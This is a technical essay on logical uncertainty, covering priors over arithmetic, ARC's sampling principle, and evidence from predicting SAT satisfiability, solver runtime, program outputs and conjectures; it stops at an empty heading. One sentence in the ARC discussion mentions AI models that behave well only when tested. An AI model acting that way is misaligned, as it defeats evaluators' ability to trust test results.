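Under a smooth prior, evaluating a function at some points changes the estimates at others, but under a prior that treats the values as independent, it doesn't. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating the average of the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest, over the first 2³⁰ numbers. A sampler who tries 1,000 numbers and gets a total of 40 estimates the average as 40/1,000. If the prior treats the values as independent with mean zero, the 1,000 results give no information about the others, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or practically zero.

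This second estimate is better if the assumptions hold. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the total over the first *x* numbers grows no faster than √x, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of *x*. A total of *x* coin tosses behaves in roughly the same way. Under the coin-toss model, the average over 2³⁰ numbers would typically be about 0.00003 from zero.

Such a prior can also respond too little to evidence. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a program that has output 1 on all 100 test inputs, when a simple argument suggests an average of 0. It recommends estimating the average as 100/2ⁿ, where *n* is the input length in bits, until someone explains why the program keeps outputting 1. This caution is meant for AI models that might behave well only when tested. It seems wrong as a rule for ordinary credences. Someone who thinks the outputs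 are probably coin tosses, but gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the program always outputting 1, should be almost certain that it always does after seeing a hundred 1s.

A bounded reasoner with a prior for a discrete problem can still learn from its evaluations, as long as the prior gives some probability to patterns. Smoothness is one such pattern. The reasoner can often verify it in advance, and it makes nearly every evaluation informative about the function's values at nearby points.

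### Priors over every sentence

Cramér's model covers one family of claims, but a prior over all sentences of arithmetic must also cover generalizations such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Treating the cases of a generalization as independent works badly, because if each case has credence 0.99, the credence that a thousand cases all hold is about 0.00004, and the credence that all of the infinitely many cases hold is 0.

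In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed the condition that one's credence that every number has some property should equal the limit, as *n* grows, of one's credence that the first *n* numbers all have it. Under this condition, if a generalization starts with a positive credence, observing more and more cases that fit it raises that credence toward 1. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proved in 2013 that some priors over an expressive logical language satisfy this condition and allow evidence to confirm generalizations.

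For arithmetic, though, Gaifman's condition requires more than logical omniscience. A coherent prior that includes the axioms already gives credence 1 to every true case of Goldbach's conjecture, since each case has a proof. If the conjecture is true, the condition also requires the prior to give credence 1 to the conjecture itself, even if the axioms cannot prove it. No program can compute a coherent prior that includes the axioms and meets this condition.

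Abram Demski proposed a prior that a program can at least approximate. It is defined by a procedure that starts with the axioms and keeps drawing random sentences, mostly short ones, accepting each unless it contradicts what has already been accepted. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the procedure eventually accepts it. Goldbach's conjecture has a positive credence because the procedure might draw it early. But the procedure might instead draw "Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the axioms cannot refute this sentence, no number of successful cases will rule it out, so the credence in the conjecture need not approach 1 even if every case holds.

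In a 2014 MIRI report, Will Sawin and Demski proved an impossibility result showing that this defect extends beyond one proposal. They considered computable credences that approach 1 for every true claim of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can run the test. Under some plausible coherence conditions, such credences must end up very low for some true claims of the form "for every number there is another that passes this test". The twin prime conjecture has this second form.

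A self-referring sentence shows why. Let G be the sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the credence in G is below 0.01". Suppose G is false. Then from some day on, the credence in G is always at least 0.01. That is a true claim of the "every number passes" form, so the credence in it approaches 1. But it implies that G is false, so the credence in G must approach 0, which contradicts its staying at or above 0.01. G is therefore true, and its credence falls below 0.01 infinitely often. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

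A theory of logical uncertainty has to give up some desirable property. Logical inductors, for example, don't become certain of true generalizations that the axioms can't prove. Numerical methods don't require a similar sacrifice, because none of the curves they work with describes the reasoner's own credences.

Updating such a prior on proofs can also lower the credence in a statement that nobody has proved anything against. Suppose A and B are independent, each with credence 1/2, and someone proves that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so conditionalizing lowers the credence in A to 1/3. If someone proves that A also implies C, D and other independent statements with credence 1/2, each proof halves the odds on A. After ten proofs, the odds are about 1 to 1,000. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that, for a broad class of priors, someone who chooses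 which theorems to prove can shift credences in this way without limit. It compares this to losing confidence in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which uses a version of Demski's prior that checks only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and assumes the reasoner learns sentences in the order they are drawn. Every sentence that those rules have not excluded keeps some minimum chance of coming next, so no one can push its credence to 0. The credences also become coherent in the limit. However, the chance of drawing each sentence is a free choice, and nothing in the construction makes it match how often claims of that kind are true, which is the information Cramér's model started from.

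### Structure that a reasoner can find

The evidence suggests that whether a problem has structure matters more than whether it is smooth or discrete. The smooth function with bumps at the satisfying assignments is as hard as satisfiability. The primes are discrete, yet they have a prior that predicts their counts to within a fraction of a percent. A prior needs a known regularity that connects the answers, such as a bound on slopes or a rule about remainders. Smooth problems are easier in practice because their regularities are often easy to identify and lead to fast calculations.

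The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about estimating the average output of a known computation over random inputs. According to the conjecture, every family of computations has an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time and doesn't assume that unseen outputs resemble the ones it has seen. The estimator may use a short explanation of the particular computation's structure.

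In the first version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer, just as a short program can contain the answer to any single question. The Alignment Research Center fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for a question chosen at random from many related ones. The principle also allows for computations with no further structure. Suppose a program depends on only ten of its input bits and happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator has to check the combinations itself.

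A proof of the principle would show that the averages of discrete computations are no harder to reason about than those of smooth ones. A counterexample would be a family of computations whose averages sampling can detect but no short explanation can account for. This kind of reasoning would then fail for some discrete facts, however capable the reasoner.

Even a proof of the principle might not help a bounded reasoner, who would still have to find the explanation. The Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. The structure would still exist, but only someone who had watched the program being written could use it. The Center therefore also studies a stronger version of the principle, in which one algorithm builds the explanation while another produces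 the computation, in a similar amount of time.

Both versions concern averages over many inputs, so neither would settle what credence to give a single remote digit of π. A credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 rests on our knowing of no structure in the digits, and one good argument could change it.

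## Evidence from predicting satisfiability and solver runtime

Researchers can generate thousands of logical formulas, record a credence that each is satisfiable, and then solve them all to check the credences. This tests whether credences about discrete facts can be accurate before anyone computes the answers.

### Where the answer is hardest to guess

The standard test class is random 3-SAT. Each clause contains three different variables, picked at random, and each variable is negated with probability 1/2. Most formulas with few clauses per variable have many satisfying assignments. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, large formulas change abruptly from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) places this change at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where a random formula is as likely to be satisfiable as not.

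Exact solving also takes longest near this point. With fewer clauses, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions, and with more, it soon runs into a contradiction. In *The SAT Phase Transition*, Gent and Walsh found this easy-hard-easy pattern in several classes of random formulas, although difficulty varied much more in classes that mix clauses of different lengths.

Far from the transition, a predictor can form a good credence from the ratio of clauses to variables alone. Nearly every large random formula with 3.5 clauses per variable is satisfiable, so a credence near 1 is accurate and calibrated, but it reflects only the base rate. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) found in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* that most of the language models they tested scored well at this ratio while calling nearly every formula satisfiable. At the transition the base rate is 1/2, so a predictor can beat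 guessing only by using features of the particular formula.

### From features to a credence

In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated 1,000 formulas at the phase transition for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. The largest took an exact solver a median of ten hours. For each formula they computed 61 features, such as how often variables occur together. They trained a forest of 99 decision trees to predict whether a formula was satisfiable, using 60 percent of the formulas of each size, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was between 68 and 76 percent, against 50 percent for guessing.

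They left out features that come from running a solver briefly, because a brief run can solve a small formula outright. Their earlier predictor, which used such features, reached 86 percent accuracy at 400 variables, compared with 72 percent for the new one. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from solving formulas instead of predicting their status.

Xu and colleagues also built a single tree with two features, simple enough to follow by hand. One feature is the average imbalance between plain and negated occurrences over all variables. At the transition, a variable occurs about 13 times. If 9 of those occurrences are plain and 4 are negated, its imbalance is 2 × |9/13 − 1/2|, or 0.38. A lopsided variable is easier to set because one choice satisfies most of its clauses.

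The other feature comes from an easier version of the problem in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. The negation of *x* counts as 1 − *x*, and the three terms in every clause must add up to at least 1. Among the values that meet this condition, a standard algorithm finds those with the largest total over all clauses. Each value's distance from the nearest whole number measures how far the variable is from being true or false. The feature is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. If four variables have the values 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the distances are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the feature equals 1. If all four have the value 1/2, it equals 0.

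Each feature is then rescaled by subtracting its average over formulas of the same size and dividing by its standard deviation. The tree has three outcomes:

- If the distances vary more than average (a rescaled value above 0.0047), it predicts "satisfiable".
- If they don't, but the rescaled imbalance is above 0.165, it also predicts "satisfiable".
- Otherwise it predicts "unsatisfiable".

If a formula's rescaled values are −0.8 for the distances and −0.3 for the imbalance, the tree predicts "unsatisfiable". Across the 21 sizes, this prediction was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, so 0.25 is a reasonable credence that the formula is satisfiable. The first rule was right 60 to 70 percent of the time and the second about half the time, which suggests credences of 0.65 and 0.5.

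Xu and colleagues trained this tree only on formulas with 100 variables, but the three credences would have been calibrated to within roughly five percentage points at every size up to 600 variables. They are not very informative, however, because their average squared-error penalties are about 0.19, 0.23 and 0.25, and always answering 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25.

The tree finds some structure in individual formulas, but only enough to sort them into three groups, and it gives every formula in a group the same credence. In effect, it replaces the base rate of a broad class with the base rates of three narrower ones. The full forest makes finer distinctions. It was almost always right when nearly all its trees agreed, and right about half the time when they split evenly. That pattern is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the share of trees voting "satisfiable" is a calibrated credence.

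### Networks that read the whole formula

In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave neural networks the formulas themselves instead of chosen features. They used 10,000 formulas at each of 11 sizes. Their networks' output does not depend on the order of clauses and variables, which has no effect on satisfiability. Two designs averaged 79 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for a random forest using the 2012 features. An image-recognition network, whose output does depend on the order, never exceeded 50.5 percent.

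The designs' results differed more when the networks were trained on small formulas and tested on large ones. Each layer of an exchangeable network has its own parameters, while a message-passing network applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Accuracy on 600-variable formulas | Trained on 600 variables | Trained on 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with computed features | 81% | 74% |
| Exchangeable network | 84% | 81% |
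| Message-passing network | 82% | 68% |

The exchangeable network evidently learned something that holds across formula sizes. An exact solver takes milliseconds on the network's training formulas and hours on the large test formulas. But all the formulas came from the same random generator, and Cameron and colleagues mention early results in which accuracy varied widely between generators. They also scored the networks on accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether an output of 0.8 justifies a credence of 0.8.

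### When the predictor runs a search

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) tested the NeuroSAT network on formulas whose satisfiability is hard to predict from the usual statistics. The researchers added random clauses until a formula first became unsatisfiable, then flipped one literal (a variable or its negation) in the last clause to make a satisfiable partner. The two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand, so a predictor that relies on averages will usually give both the same answer and be right half the time.

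NeuroSAT was right 85 percent of the time on pairs with 40 variables. However, it did this by searching for a solution, and its confident "satisfiable" is the result of that search. It outputs "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until its internal values settle into a satisfying assignment, then switches to "satisfiable" with high confidence. Selsam and colleagues could read a correct assignment from those values for 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas.

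The weak output, "unsatisfiable", is closer to a prediction. NeuroSAT gave this answer for 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 27 percent of the satisfiable ones. If the prior credence in satisfiability is 1/2, the answer lowers it to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.96), or 0.22, by Bayes' rule. A failed search is evidence of unsatisfiability here, much as a passed primality test is evidence that a number is prime.

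The search also worked on unfamiliar formulas. With four times as many steps as in training, it solved a quarter of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables. With still more steps, it solved 85 percent of 4,888 formulas that encode problems about small graphs. All of these were satisfiable, so the result doesn't measure calibration. The search is also inefficient. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), NeuroSAT took eight times as long as simulated annealing, a classical heuristic, on random formulas just below the transition.

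When Selsam and colleagues hid one of a few small contradictions in every unsatisfiable training formula, however, the same design reached 100 percent accuracy, apparently by memorizing those contradictions. Perfect accuracy on a class of formulas may therefore only mean that the class has a recognizable feature.

### Formulas with identical statistics

No amount of training lets these networks distinguish certain satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives an example with the conditions x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃. Making x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false satisfies all three. If the last condition becomes x₂ = x₃, no assignment works. Written as clauses, both formulas have six clauses of two literals, and every literal occurs in exactly two of them. A basic graph network, which starts every literal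 with the same value and updates it from its neighbors, cannot tell the formulas apart.

A basic graph network gives the same output for all formulas of the same size in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. The best credence it can give for any of them is therefore the base rate of satisfiability among formulas of that size. Deciding satisfiability for this class is as hard as for formulas in general. Peltonen and Wattenhofer also construct pairs of formulas that far more powerful networks can't tell apart.

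In their experiments, random formulas rarely caused this problem, but on industrial and handmade formulas from solver competitions, even an ideal network of the basic type sometimes could not distinguish literals well enough to predict a satisfying assignment. Good results on random formulas may therefore not carry over to formulas that people need to solve.

One remedy is to give the network random numbers as extra inputs. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) states that for any finite set of formulas of a given size, some such network classifies each one correctly with a probability as close to 1 as desired. But this doesn't show that training would find a network that works on new formulas. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) instead builds a linear version of the formula into the network, much like the one behind Xu and colleagues' feature.

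### Predicting how long a solver will take

Runtime predictions have worked on real-world formulas. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), Hutter, Xu and colleagues studied 11 algorithms and 35 collections of problems. For satisfiability they used 138 features, some of which came from two-second runs of other solvers. On a mixture of random, handmade and industrial competition formulas, the solver MiniSat's running times varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and a random forest's predictions were typically off by a factor of three.

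Much of this accuracy came from properties of the individual formula other than its size. On industrial formulas, runtime predictions based only on the numbers of variables and clauses were typically off by a factor of 8.7. Using the full set of features reduced this to 3.3, and using only those that took an average of 24 seconds to compute reduced it to 3.7.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that reached an hour and recorded its runtime as an hour, so a forecast of an hour counted as correct even for a formula that would have taken a year. They also drew the test formulas from the same collections as the training formulas, so the results don't show how well the forest would predict on formulas from a new application.

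The forest also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose two trees predict 100 and 1,000 seconds, or 2 and 3 in base-10 logarithms, each with a variance of 0.25. The combined prediction is 2.5, or about 316 seconds. The disagreement between the trees adds another 0.25 to the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.71, a factor of about five in either direction. Hutter and colleagues scored these distributions by the probability they gave to the actual times. That score depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the suitability of their spread, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

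The solver selector SATzilla used such predictions to choose which solver to run on each formula. It won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions, although its predictions were often accurate only to within about a factor of ten. If one solver takes ten seconds and another takes an hour, an error of that size rarely changes which one SATzilla chooses.

The probabilities a selector outputs may not be credences about which solver is fastest. *GraphBench* (2025), which covers eleven solvers and more than 100,000 formulas, trains selectors to put a probability on each solver and penalizes them for the computing time lost. Suppose solver A is faster by 10 seconds on nine formulas out of ten, and solver B is faster by 1,000 seconds on the tenth. If the selector can't tell which formula is which, it minimizes its average penalty by giving A a probability of about 0.0009. B is the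 better choice because it saves more time on average, but A is faster on 90% of the formulas, so 0.0009 is far too low as a credence that A is faster.

Credences about whether a formula is satisfiable can help predict a solver's runtime. Solvers behave differently on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2007), in *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, trained a separate runtime model for each kind and used the predicted probability of satisfiability to combine them.

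Runtime can also be predictable even when the answer isn't. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) tested solvers on formulas that encode the problem of factoring a product. For two leading solvers, the median time roughly doubled with each extra bit in the factors, so ten more bits should take about a thousand times as long. This forecast is useful, but it relies only on the factors' size and doesn't reveal what they are.

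### Runtime distributions and heavy tails

Many solvers make random choices, so their runtime on the same formula varies from run to run. A point prediction gives one typical time, while a runtime distribution gives the probability of finishing by any deadline. Suppose two formulas both have a median time of 10 seconds, and the natural logarithms of their times are normal with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The solver will finish within a minute on more than 99.9 percent of runs of the first formula, but on only 81 percent of runs of the second. The average times for the two formulas are 11 and 74 seconds.

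Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, ran five algorithms 100 times on each of thousands of problems. The lognormal shape in the example above fitted the runtimes best in most cases. They trained a small network to predict a distribution's parameters, such as its median and spread, from a problem's features. On four of seven data sets, the network's predictions for new problems scored almost as well as distributions fitted directly to those problems' own 100 runs. On a set of graph-coloring formulas, the predictions scored much worse than the fitted distributions.

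Heavy tails make both sorts of prediction harder. Suppose the probability that a run lasts longer than *t* seconds is 1/*t*, for *t* ≥ 1. The median is 2 seconds, but the average is infinite, so the average of observed runs tends to keep rising as runs are added. A point prediction of the average is then useless, and a correct prediction of the median gives no warning of very long runs. A predicted distribution can include that risk, but only if its shape allows for such a tail. Eggensperger and colleagues kept only problems that every run solved before a cutoff, so their data could show little about extreme runs. The right shape may also change with difficulty. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports that one local-search solver's times were roughly exponential on easier random formulas and lognormal on harder ones.

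Someone who knows about the tail can often avoid it. In the example, restarting each run with new random choices after 2 seconds reduces the average total time from infinity to 3.4 seconds. Running many copies at once has a similar effect. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026), on placing points in a grid with no three in a line, used 384 parallel runs and looked for the time by which at least one would almost certainly succeed. For a 99 percent chance of this, each run needs only a 1.2 percent chance of succeeding by then, so the time depends mainly on the fastest runs and hardly at all on the tail.

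The best solver can also depend on how the user values time. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) compared whole runtime distributions from a SAT competition. Anyone who doesn't care about differences between runtimes below ten seconds should prefer the winner to the solver ranked 21st, whatever their other preferences. Someone who needs an answer within a few seconds might reasonably prefer the solver ranked 21st.

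### Consequences for the five views

These results fit best with the view that credences belong to methods, which are judged by how they perform over classes of problems. Each predictor bases its probabilities on results from similar formulas, and different methods can give the same formula different credences. The tree might assign a formula 0.25 and a network might assign it 0.9, while an exact solver would eventually return 0 or 1.

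The evidence also fits Hennig and colleagues' view reasonably well, since features are computed data that one can update on by Bayes' rule. But at the transition the prior comes from a random generator with known frequencies, which an engineer with one industrial formula doesn't have. Seidenfeld and colleagues could fairly add that the tree is used for an easier question, whether formulas with these two features tend to be satisfiable. The answer helps predict whether a particular random formula is satisfiable, but it is useless for the regular formulas that graph networks cannot tell apart.

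The evidence for logical induction is indirect. The experiments show that fast traders would have something to exploit, but not how soon prices would reflect it. SATzilla is the clearest practical success for the view that credences are for choosing computations, though its success depended mostly on ranking solvers correctly.

### A more decisive test

A harder test would require calibrated credences on formulas built so that their statistics don't reveal whether they are satisfiable, and allow too little computation to find a solution. Selsam and colleagues' pairs are a good start, but with 40 variables a network can search for a solution. With several hundred variables, a short search would usually fail, and any remaining accuracy would have to come from something other than a successful search. Calibration alone wouldn't be enough, because a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly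 calibrated on such pairs. The test should also count how often the predictor gets both members of a pair right, as Zhang and colleagues do.

It should include formulas for which 1/2 is the best available credence. Kosoy and Appel's example of a one-way function provides such formulas, because a formula can state that some input produces a given output and has an odd number of 1s in the selected positions. A predictor trained on other formulas might still output 0.9 because these look superficially similar to some of them. If its output moved to about 1/2 without retraining, and it stayed accurate and calibrated elsewhere, its credences would reflect what it can work out about a formula. If its outputs stayed far from 1/2, its calibration would hold only for the class it was trained on.

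## Evidence from predicting program outputs and the truth of conjectures

A predictor trained on random formulas gives credences only about random formulas, but Savage's bettor might have to bet on any discrete fact. Large language models are the closest we have to a general-purpose source of such credences. One can ask the same model what a program will print, whether the program will ever stop, and whether a conjecture is true.

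### What a program will print

In 2014 Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a neural network to read short synthetic programs one character at a time and write what they print. A later benchmark, CRUXEval, uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A model receives a function and an input and has to predict the output, which a computer could find almost instantly by running the function.

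A language model that works through a program line by line in writing is computing the output, though more slowly and less reliably than running the program would. If it answers at once, it is closer to estimating. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the network does some computation before producing its first word, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of steps the program takes.

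Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, tested one model with and without intermediate steps. Their Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and learned partly from execution traces, which list a program's variables after every line it runs. On the CRUXEval benchmark, it gave the right output 66.6 percent of the time when it answered at once, 87.7 percent when it first wrote out the whole trace, and 94.3 percent when it reasoned freely in words. Two thirds is a good score for immediate exact answers, though the benchmark's functions are very short.

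The gap is wider for longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming contest problems. In each case, the model must predict, without executing any code, the output for an input that gives a short run, the output for one that gives a longer run, and the values of some variables during and after a loop in the longer run. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three models, with reasoning set to high and with it off (or at the minimum, for GPT-5.6 Sol).

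| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

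Qwen's accuracy with reasoning falls by almost half on the longer runs, while its accuracy without reasoning hardly changes. This is the most suggestive of the three models' results, since we would expect it if Qwen's immediate answers don't follow the program's steps at all. The other two models lose accuracy on longer runs even without reasoning. Changing the input also changes the answer as well as the length of the run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of run length.

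A reasoner can also predict a program's output without simulating every step. One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and counts the substrings whose digits give 1 when combined from left to right with the logical operation NAND. The longer input repeats "01" 501 times, and the answer is 251,502. A simulator has to go through the loop 1,002 times. But someone who works out the first few steps may notice that each 0 adds one less than its position to the count and each 1 adds 2. The zeros then add 250,500 in total and the ones add 1,002.

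Someone who assumed that half of the 502,503 substrings qualify would guess about 251,250, which is within 0.1 percent of the answer but scores zero. Exact matching therefore gives no credit for good estimates. It also doesn't measure calibration, since the models gave answers without probabilities.

A program that runs for hours is impractical to simulate in writing, so its output can only be estimated. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the final output of a machine-learning program from its code and the conditions under which it will run, and derives a confidence score from the first token (word fragment) of the prediction. Because such an estimate comes with a probability, it can at least be evaluated using a theory of logical uncertainty.

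### How simulations go wrong

A reasoner who has simulated a program still needs a credence that the simulation was right. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the Code World Model's errors. In one test, a program repeatedly rearranges the values of five variables, and the model must report the final arrangement after 8 to 128 steps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps.

The usual cause was a copying error. The model wrote down a command that wasn't in the program, and every later state was then wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model still had the right values 90 percent of the time after 128 steps. If its remaining errors are independent, it makes about one error every 1,200 steps.

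Multiplying success rates like this can greatly overestimate accuracy, though. Rahmani also selected 15 text-manipulation functions that the model handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. If errors were independent, the model should get about 79 percent of chains of five right, but it got only 25 percent right. It made no errors in 70 attempts on chains of five functions for numbers, lists and other kinds of data. Rahmani attributes the text failures to the way language models split text into tokens, which can change completely when a neighboring character changes.

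So the credence that a simulation is correct depends on facts about the simulator that nobody can learn from the program. This part of the uncertainty is ordinary empirical uncertainty, and the natural evidence to use is the simulator's record on similar programs.

### Whether a program will stop

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. The class of all halting questions therefore falls outside MacFie's theory, which requires an algorithm that can settle every question in the class. Simulation can show that a program halts, but however long it runs, it can't by itself show that a program never will. Researchers test predictors on programs whose behavior is already known.

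Copet and colleagues tested models on 230 small Python programs, half of which halt on every input. To get credit for saying that a program can run forever, a model also had to name an input that kept the program running for more than five seconds. The Code World Model scored 0.37 when it answered at once, and two other models scored 0.43 and 0.49. Always answering "halts" would score 0.5. With reasoning, the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both reached 0.94. Because a correct verdict with a bad input counted as wrong, the low scores don't quite show that the immediate answers were worse than coin tosses, but they offer no sign of a useful immediate estimate.

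*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict if a program halts on every input. It used 2,328 C programs from a competition for software verification tools. The median program was about 6,000 tokens long, and about two thirds of the programs halt on every input. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, had an F1 score of 0.98 on programs that halt and 0.97 on those that may not. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, scored 0.73 and 0.49. Results got worse as programs got longer.

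The competition's own scoring is more interesting here because it rewards answering "unknown" when unsure. A correct "halts" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores 0. Answering "halts" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only when the credence that the program halts is above 32/34, or about 0.94. Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program from a model and changed the verdict to "unknown" whenever the answers disagreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's total from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o's from −5,145 to 546.

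Disagreement among a model's answers evidently identifies many of its mistakes, so an answer's share of the votes is a plausible starting point for a credence. But the experiment only separated unanimous votes from split ones. It doesn't show that the credence should be 0.7 after a seven-to-three vote, or 0.94 after a unanimous one.

The models were also much better at giving verdicts than at supporting them. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, a checking tool accepted its description of the endless run only 41 percent of the time. One could read this gap as a sign of estimating ability, since a good credence should provide correct verdicts without a proof. But some of the gap may come from the awkward format required for the descriptions. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 87 percent of first attempts when it could simply state which inputs cause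 the endless run, compared with 80 percent in the competition's format.

### Confidence on mathematical questions

One can get a model's credence directly by asking how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) did this with 15 models and one human tester on several kinds of question. In mathematics, nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated. Across all questions, the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average squared-error penalty of 0.103, and the human had 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the penalty for guessing among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence each time.

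The good result for mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because the questions were easy for these models. A model that gets nearly every answer right can score well by assigning near-certainty to all of them, so open problems are a harder test.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling in one or two sessions. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each a probability of success, then worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

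| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 and above | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The model's stated chances of success add up to about 54 successes, but it had only 9. Its average penalty was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5 every time. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. In the case it rated at 90 percent, it reduced the problem to inequalities that it then couldn't prove.

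Selecting problems that look easy would not produce this result if the forecaster were calibrated. Many of those problems will turn out to be hard, but a calibrated forecaster still succeeds on 60 percent of the problems it rates at 0.6, even if it considers only problems with high ratings.

The ratings would help someone decide what to work on first, since a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. But they add little as credences, even after correction. Someone who already knew the results could have lowered the penalty to about 0.087 by subtracting the average excess of 0.513 from every rating, or to 0.093 by ignoring the ratings and giving every conjecture a credence of 0.103, the actual success rate.

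These ratings are also credences in the model's own success, not in the truth of the conjectures. Someone can be 95 percent sure that a conjecture is true and still see only a 5 percent chance of proving it this month. Success could mean either a proof or a counterexample, so a rating of 0.8 doesn't indicate whether the model expected the conjecture to be true or false.

### How often conjectures are true

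A reasoner might base its initial credence in an unfamiliar conjecture on how often conjectures turn out to be true. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had three successively stronger OpenAI models try to settle a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84 percent of these passed a review by another instance of the same model. No human experts checked them.

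If that is roughly right, a person who gives every new conjecture a credence of 0.9 is far too confident. But the proportion among the settled conjectures may not hold for the rest, because false conjectures with small counterexamples are easy to settle. Counterexamples outnumbered proofs only in the first two rounds. In the third, after the easier cases had been settled, there were 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

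Some of the counterexamples also looked like technicalities, such as a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. Someone could sensibly have credence 0.9 in the intended conjecture and 0.5 in the conjecture as written. Claims about a digit of π don't have this ambiguity.

Checking many cases of a conjecture does not always give much reassurance that it is true. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. One of these conjectures, by Zhi-Wei Sun, is that the numbers 2ᵏ − k produce every possible remainder on division by *n* before *k* reaches a certain limit. A Claude model disproved it with the counterexample *n* = 550,172.

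### Three conjectures settled in 2026

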